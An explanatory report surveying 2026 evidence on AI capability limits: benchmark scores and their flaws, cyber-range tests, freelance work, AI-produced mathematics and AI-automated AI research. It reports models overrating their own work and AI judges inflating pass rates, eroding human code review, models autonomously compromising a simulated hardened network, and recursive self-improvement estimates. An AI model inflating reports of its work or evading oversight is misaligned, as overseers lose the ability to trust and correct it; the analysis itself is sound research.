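The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation makes the ARC-AGI tests to measure how far AI falls short of people at learning new skills efficiently. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the puzzles rely only on basic knowledge that children typically have before the age of four, so training on most of the internet should be little help. ARC-AGI-2, from early 2025, kept the format but used more complex puzzles that require more generalisation. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on it by July 2026.

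ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the grid puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, and unnecessary actions lower it sharply. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 30% of the games. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public ones.

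At launch, as Particle News reported, every leading model scored below 1%.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (best at launch) | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two columns aren't comparable. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old material with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to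 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much. Some of the model's apparent inability to learn was therefore caused by the harness removing what it needed to remember.

ARC Prize now reports results from both a standard harness and one that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with its reasoning preserved, and 96.7% in the same harness with its reasoning effort set to "none". Oddly, in the standard harness Astra did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. When both models use the same harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

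The standard harness is fairer for comparing models. But a ceiling concerns the best the whole system can do, and developers are free to give their models memory, so the 99.9% matters more here. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's records depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That criticism doesn't fit the ARC-AGI-3 result well, because keeping the reasoning and summarising long records are general features that OpenAI also uses in its products. ARC Prize makes the better objection that a future AGI should manage with only its own notes, a standard Astra is still some way from meeting.

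The makers had also expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even in the games it solved, but that forecast failed within six months. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

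### When the answer key is wrong

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Tier 4 contains the research-level problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 (13%) in one run, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% on the current version, so it would have missed one of the 43 problems.

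Those two scores come from different sets of problems because the old set contained many errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, so 19 of the original 50 had errors. If the answer key had been wrong for all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. Models would have appeared to level off there, and someone would probably have blamed a lack of mathematical ability. The actual distortion may have been smaller, since an error in a problem doesn't always change its answer.

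Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier correction involving two problems. The grading program was at fault on one, and when Epoch AI regraded old attempts, it found that GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 had already solved it. The other problem had a mistake in its wording, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected version.

Mistakes like these attract little attention while models fail almost every problem, but they matter more as models improve, because broken problems then make up a growing share of the failures. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* collects posts from Epoch AI saying that correcting errors across all four tiers raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. A faulty test may therefore still show which model is best, but not how close that model is to a limit.

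In May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. After human review, the final figure across all four tiers was 42%. Before anyone calls a plateau on a hard test a ceiling, experts should rework the problems that all the best models fail, starting with those where different models give the same "wrong" answer.

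### When the score flatters the model

A test can also exaggerate progress, most crudely when a model has seen the answers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, with solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. Across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-back problems (25%) at least once, and three of the 28 that OpenAI has (11%). The numbers are small, but memorised answers would have produced the opposite pattern. If Epoch AI kept its held-back problems separate in the new version, a model that missed only one problem in 43 must have solved nearly all the held-back ones.

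Training on similar problems is harder to rule out. Claude Opus 5 made the first big jump on ARC-AGI-3, and The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed it after the format of the games had become public. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, but it could have trained the model on puzzles of the same kind without seeing the private ones. On Witness, a private test of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 was only statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, which suggests that part of its lead on ARC-AGI-3 was specific to that test. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came later still.

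People can also engineer the software around a model for one particular test, which means they do some of the problem-solving. The evidence on Astra is more favourable here. In a separate setup where Astra could run code, ARC Prize saw the model do this task-specific engineering itself. It wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver that it extended with rules for combat and moving patrols.

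Finally, tests with checkable answers leave out some of a mathematician's work. FrontierMath's grader checks only the final answer, so a model can earn the point with a computation and a well-chosen guess, while a mathematician would still need to prove the result. The problem writers have also already decided what was worth asking and made sure that an answer exists.

High scores on hard questions can also hide failures on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. (The title plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert-level questions.) The prompts came in families of four related ones. The five best models got 96–98% of prompts right at the first attempt, but on average they got all four right in only 85.8% of families.

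The drop is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four out of four only 88.5% of the time. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. That could matter a great deal for work that depends on looking at things, such as reading a gel or inspecting a mechanical part, but hardly at all for writing software.

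### Danger levels that developers have declared reached

Crossing one of the developers' danger levels might have real-world effects, unlike passing a puzzle test. When OpenAI released Astra, it confirmed its suspicion from August that the model meets its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI says this means that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

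A company isn't an ideal judge of whether its own model has crossed a threshold the company set. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested the models independently. It uses simulated company networks called ranges, in which a model has to carry out an entire attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. No publicly released model had completed it before April 2026, according to CursDeGuvernare's Romanian report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy"*. Models were soon finishing such exercises, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains weren't limited to one family of models.

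AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Earlier ranges had contained a planted route to the target. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a security-reviewed network with no planted route. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

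GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete.

The result is a little weaker than the headlines suggested. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. The network had automated defences but no security team to notice an attack and respond. AISI also switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions. The test therefore shows that the models can take over a hardened network from the inside when nobody is watching,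 but not whether they could get in from outside or evade a security team. The error can't explain the difference between the models if Sol started from the same position. Twelve successes in twelve attempts also make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely.

Other cyber tests still leave room at the top. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that evaluates models' security skills, compares Astra with Sol on attacks against real software and hardware:

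| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels aren't a reliable guide to what is difficult for models. Two models are too few to tell whether the zero at the highest difficulty level marks a real limit or just a few challenges that the next model will solve.

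In biology and chemistry, developers have reported models reaching only lower levels. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which rates the model "High" in these fields, one level below "Critical". The blog post also notes a slight decline on the tests for the High level and small gains on those for the Critical level. Developers can let a model attack a simulated network, but they can't safely run the equivalent test in biology, so ratings there rest on more indirect evidence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement.

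### From checkable tests to open-ended work

Cyberattacks resemble these tests more closely than science does, because an attacker finds out almost at once whether an attempt has worked, and a model can try again until it succeeds. To pass Zero Energy, a model had to produce a particular administrator's credential, which is the sort of thing a real intruder would want. AISI's result is therefore fairly good evidence about real attacks on unwatched networks. FrontierMath results are much weaker evidence about research, where a bad choice of question may not become apparent for a year. Language models can thus cross a high-impact cyber threshold and still be stuck below the threshold for automating science.

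ARC Prize acknowledges a similar limit in its own test. The games have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.

Models will probably do badly on a new test meant to be out of reach, at least at first. Test makers have little reason to publish a hard test that models already pass, so scores on the newest one nearly always suggest a ceiling, and a low score at launch is very weak evidence. Low scores would be much stronger evidence if they lasted through several generations of models with memory and tools, on open-ended problems graded by experts who didn't know who had done the work. Scores that rose to the level of good human researchers would rule out a ceiling below automated research, provided that the problems were new and the models had not trained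 on the judges' preferences.

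## Results in real work and on open scientific problems

Software that people use, designs that clients pay for and theorems that mathematicians wanted proved are better evidence of useful ability than test scores. By these measures, language models achieved much more in 2026 than a year earlier, but less than their test scores suggest. This is partly because the models can't yet do some of the work, and partly because people can't check or use all of the output fast enough. Only the first problem could point to a ceiling, and it has been shrinking quickly in freelance work, where researchers have measured it most directly.

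### From code to products

Programmers save their changes in batches called commits. They open a pull request to ask colleagues to accept changes into the shared code, and they publish a release to deliver a new version to users. AI can greatly increase the number of commits without increasing the number of releases much.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits by 40%. Agents that work interactively with the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%, so each release took about twice as many commits. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

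Part of the loss may come from the unit, since an agent might simply save its work more often than a person does. The economists' explanation is that human work elsewhere in the process holds back the gain. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is worth little without more of the other. A standard formula with that elasticity is

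output = (½ × a^(−3) + ½ × h^(−3))^(−1/3)

where a is the AI's contribution and h is human effort, both starting at 1. (The equal weights are only for illustration.) If a rises by 180% and h stays the same, output rises by 24%. If a rises without limit, output still rises by only 26%. A model that merely writes more code can't get past that limit, but a model that takes over some of the human work can. Like the bottleneck formula for AI research, this one treats the division of labour as fixed.

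Total usage is an even less direct measure of ability. People have limited time for apps, so even a very good new app may mostly take users from existing ones.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a company with 802 developers and a mandate to double output, where work piled up at code review. Pull requests reached 2.09 times the baseline on one measure, and their total volume reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, by which time AI wrote about 90% of them. The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

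If those shares apply to the total volume, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, and the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The company kept up by letting some work skip human review. AI-written pull requests changed about 56% more lines than others and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, but the company accepted them at the same rate. The equal acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality, because overloaded reviewers may accept code they would otherwise question. Data on later faults in the unreviewed code would be better evidence of whether human review was a needless delay or something the models couldn't replace.

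Human review has fallen less in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations. By the end of the period, at least 17% of pull requests contained code with traces of AI authorship. The human review rate for pull requests without such traces stayed at about 80% throughout, and the rate for those with them was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis gives each contributor equal weight, so a few heavy users probably account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

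### Work that a client would accept

Tests built from paid work come closer to separating what models can do from how firms use them, because the model does the whole task and a person only judges the result. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks come with instructions and reference files and take a professional about seven hours on average. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), judges in blind comparisons on 220 tasks rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the human expert's 47.6% of the time. Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025.

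The same model completed only 2.5% of the projects in a test of freelance work, although the previous result would suggest that office work was nearly automated. Mazeika and colleagues built this test from projects that freelancers had already done for pay (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. On average, the projects took the freelancers about 25 hours and were worth about $600. Human judges compare each result with the professional's, and the AI passes only if its work is at least as good.

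| System | Projects passed, out of 240 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch (October 2025) | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

The best result rose sixfold in under eight months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a slightly higher score, 16.1%.) Some of the rise probably came from a better setup. The three newest models had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each piece of work, which the first then revised. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the default, because its tokens cost more.

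The failures that the Center for AI Safety describes suggest that models are still poor at operating professional software and judging their own work. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but its prongs were not of professional quality. The models tended to overrate their work, which is why the critic helped.

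An AI judge had the same weaknesses. The researchers adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, then used it on two new ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked models in nearly the right order. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it to catch the fake bathroom picture, and current agents are bad at that. A company that let AI check such work could believe it had automated two to three times as much as it had.

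The models' pass rate was the same or slightly higher on projects that took a person longer, unlike on the software tasks METR uses for its time horizons. The models couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Yet they could finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. A model's limits in this kind of work therefore depend more on the skill required than on the length of the job, and we couldn't use a rising time horizon in software to predict when models will gain the missing skills.

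Newer tests cover office work, though some only compare models with one another. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reports that GPT-6 Astra led the company's version of a business workflow test with 69%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 60%. On long knowledge-work assignments, Astra's analysis improved but its presentation got worse. These scores don't show how often an employer would accept the work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that even a very high score on the Remote Labor Index or GDPval would leave a gap, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, whereas people in real jobs also have to find out what needs doing.

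### Solving open problems on a budget

The answer to an unsolved mathematical problem can't be in a model's training data, and mathematicians wanted it before any AI attempted the problem. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of such problems, some deep and some that nobody had tried hard to solve, so Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues them, to choose 68 that were both significant and difficult. He chose only problems for which a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

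Models have to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Models had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, at costs of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and varied setups. This raised the number of problems solved to five and cost over $220,000 in compute. Astra solved the original two problems every time, a third in two of four attempts, and the other two in one of three attempts each. It made another 172 attempts at the remaining problems and solved none. Its average success rate on those problems under these conditions was therefore probably below 2%, too low for a few more attempts to help much.

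Yet by 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, up from none in August, according to Epoch AI's count, which includes solutions from anyone, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from mathematical papers by an unreleased model, which OpenAI released in October. This was about a month after Astra's 3% result, so that result did not mark a ceiling on AI mathematics.

The requirement to use Lean also held the score down. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances in an 18-page proof. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite. The 18-page proof would count as a breakthrough to a mathematician but would earn no credit on this test until the Lean version was complete.

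### Checked, correct and understood

OpenAI's more famous claims concern problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated solution to one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and the question was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. The system's answer was that it can. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, or about a century of agent time in total, and that another model then spent 17 hours writing a Lean version of the solution.

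Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was technically correct (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). But Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the 166-page paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The institute that awards the prize had not accepted the solution when OpenAI announced it, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the money.

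The proof is more certain than the AI's share of the discovery. OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumour that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved a related problem. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the two alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. If the allegation were true, the result would still show great technical ability, but it would be weaker evidence that models can find the crucial idea themselves.

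In October, OpenAI published 722 AI-written math manuscripts on 372 groups of results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answers one problem, OpenAI judged about 9% of the attempts significant enough to publish. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro reasoning.

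Most of these results still need checking. About 42% of the main ones have a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some serious errors and worries most about the majority without a Lean proof. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. That list could also help researchers look for a ceiling, since a pattern in thousands of failures might reveal more than the successes do.

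Lean can't determine whether a theorem is the one people wanted. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. A group of physicists later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile but specific blog post, argues that the code proves a weak form of existence that the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes. If that is right, the proof can have no logical errors and still not count towards the prize.

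In November, Alpöge made the even bigger claim that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report. The summary says researchers have verified the proof but doesn't name them, so the result is best treated as unconfirmed.

People can find a proof useful before they fully understand it. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the prize problems, had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood it. James Maynard of Oxford made a similar point about the Navier–Stokes result, saying that mathematicians had learned very little from it so far. This lack of understanding limits the value of the results, but it is a weak argument that language models will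 reach a low ceiling. A system that produces correct proofs faster than experts can read them has already passed one threshold for doing mathematics, even if it can't explain those proofs.

### Evidence from biology

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to the New York Times, a group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The discovery may be real and the collaboration useful, but this case doesn't show what Claude would have found alone. To find that out, someone would have to compare the group's earlier notes with the record of its conversations with Claude.

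A controlled experiment avoids disputes over credit. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial of AI help in the laboratory with 153 novices and found no significant difference on the main endpoint. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is old evidence about what language models can do, and it can't rule out a moderate benefit even from those models. In a trial this size, with two equal groups and a success rate of about half, a difference of 15 percentage points would fall just short of significance. The trial also tested whether AI helps beginners carry out laboratory work, not whether it can choose the right experiment for a specialist.

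### Missing ability or slow adoption

A human bottleneck can be a sign that models lack an ability. If a company makes people review all its AI-written code, either the code is too unreliable to release without review, or it is reliable enough and the company doesn't trust it yet. Both would produce the same drop from commits to releases, so we can't tell from the software studies which explanation is right.

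The Remote Labor Index is more informative because slow adoption can't explain failures like a faulty ring or a faked picture. Even with generous time and tools, the models it tested lacked something they needed for about 84% of the projects. The case that this gap is permanent is much weaker, since the best system went from 6 successful projects to 38 in under eight months. Slow adoption is a better explanation in mathematics, where models have produced results faster than people can verify or absorb them, though some of the remaining work is finding the models' mistakes.

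A software company could test whether the model's ability or its own way of working limits its output by keeping the same model for a year while it reorganised reviewing and testing. If releases rose without more faults, the old way of working had been the obstacle. If they rose only after a better model arrived, the model's ability was probably the limit. A faster test would be to assign similar pull requests at random to human or AI review and count the faults in each group six months later.

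For freelance projects, researchers could record how long a professional needs to repair each result that a client would reject. If the repairs took ten minutes, the model would have nearly automated the job, but it would have contributed little if the professional had to start again. In mathematics, developers could register problems before attempting them, publish the failures, and later count how many of the results other researchers had built on.

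If new models kept failing at the same kinds of work, such as judging a design, the performance ceiling would probably be too low for much professional and scientific work. If those failures disappeared but sales and published discoveries barely rose, the obstacle would lie with the people and institutions that use the models.

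## Whether AI research done by AI can raise the ceiling

Automated AI research differs from every other threshold because a system that reaches it could raise the ceiling. It therefore matters whether models become useful for AI research before they can do everything else that transformative work requires.

Suppose the current approach levels off between the two, and people alone would need ten years to find a better one. According to the bottleneck formula, the wait would fall to five years if models did half of the researchers' work, and to one year if they did 90%. But if nine of the ten years were spent waiting for an idea that the models can't supply, their help would save at most one year. Measurements so far show that AI does much of the engineering in AI research, but there is little evidence that it can supply the ideas.

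### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic rates its research work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did at least large pieces under close direction for over 90% of the work, but none of the work was rated AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's own models rated the work using Slack messages and other internal records. Bias in those models could inflate the 26%, but it could explain the rise only if it had grown enormously in six months.

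The share of work that AI leads does not measure how much AI speeds up research. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times faster. This is consistent with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports no sustained twofold acceleration, the company's own threshold.

Staff perceive a larger effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll answered by 130 employees on the company's research teams. Their median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Even if output did rise fourfold, progress could speed up less than twofold if the extra work has to wait at another stage, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* identifies human code review as the new constraint.

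OpenAI says it already has its "research intern", and its researchers use agents much more than they used to. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. That suggests OpenAI finds the agents worth paying for, but spending is an input to research, and the results could have grown much less.

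Results on set tasks are more impressive. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

That code evidently left a lot of room for improvement. METR ran a harder test with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, in which 82 improvements had already made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that six AI models, given up to $10,000 each, made only small contributions when they started from the March 2026 record. The budget partly explains this. METR estimates, very roughly, that each 1% speed-up had cost about $2,500 in human work, so people would have gained only about 4%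 for the same money.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot picks the low-hanging fruit, a fast start is weak evidence of how high it can reach.

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that left more room for ideas. Claude agents had to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, for a strong model that did no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, for one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two people, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also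 chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always check whether they were making progress.

### Two questions without a scoring rule

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without a scoring rule. The agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data have changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would any submission.

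The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to patch a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, so the engineering went much better than expected. The research went less well, and both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

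The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again with a different approach, although both had spent less than half their budget for model calls.

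When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, the agent instead spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of it went on trying out hypotheses, and little was left when the agent found one worth testing properly. Its paper was also underpowered and contained no new contribution.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model or GPT-6 Astra, which came out later. Still, these failures were too plain for reviewers' bias alone to explain, and they involve the skills most needed to search for a new approach.

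Anthropic has some evidence that models' research judgment is improving. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, preferred the suggestion of the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so 50% doesn't mean a model matches a good researcher, but the rise is still informative. Choosing a better next step is also easier than deciding to throw away a week's work, which the agents in the two NeurIPS experiments never did.

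### When each gain produces a larger one

Suppose researchers improve a model by one unit, and the better model speeds up research enough to produce a further gain of r units. That gain produces another of r², and so on. If r is below 1, the gains shrink and add up to

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

As long as r stays above 1, each gain is larger than the last and the total has no limit.

| r | Tenth further gain | All gains together |
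|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | no limit |

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls a similar quantity a reproduction number, a term from epidemiology. This number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. The point where r passes 1 need not lie at any particular level of ability. Progress can be rapid while r is below 1, because companies keep adding staff and compute, and r can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

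Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate whether AI research has reached that point. They split the loop into three links:

- More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, so that a given ability takes less compute. They assume that doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency, because both have been roughly tripling each year.
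- More efficient algorithms produce more capable models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, doubling efficiency is worth about 4.5 points.
- More capable models add to research effort, and this is the link they know least about.

To keep the loop going without more people or chips, the extra 4.5 points would have to double research effort again. That takes about 15% per point. (These percentages are logarithmic, so they add instead of compounding, and a doubling counts as 69%.)

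To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues use the staff's self-reports. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. If engineers have since become four times as productive, each point raised productivity by about 9%. That makes r about 0.56, so an outside gain would grow to about 2.3 times its original size and then stop. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, in which case the loop would be even weaker.

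However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, each of the last four was worth 17%, which is above the requirement. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising.

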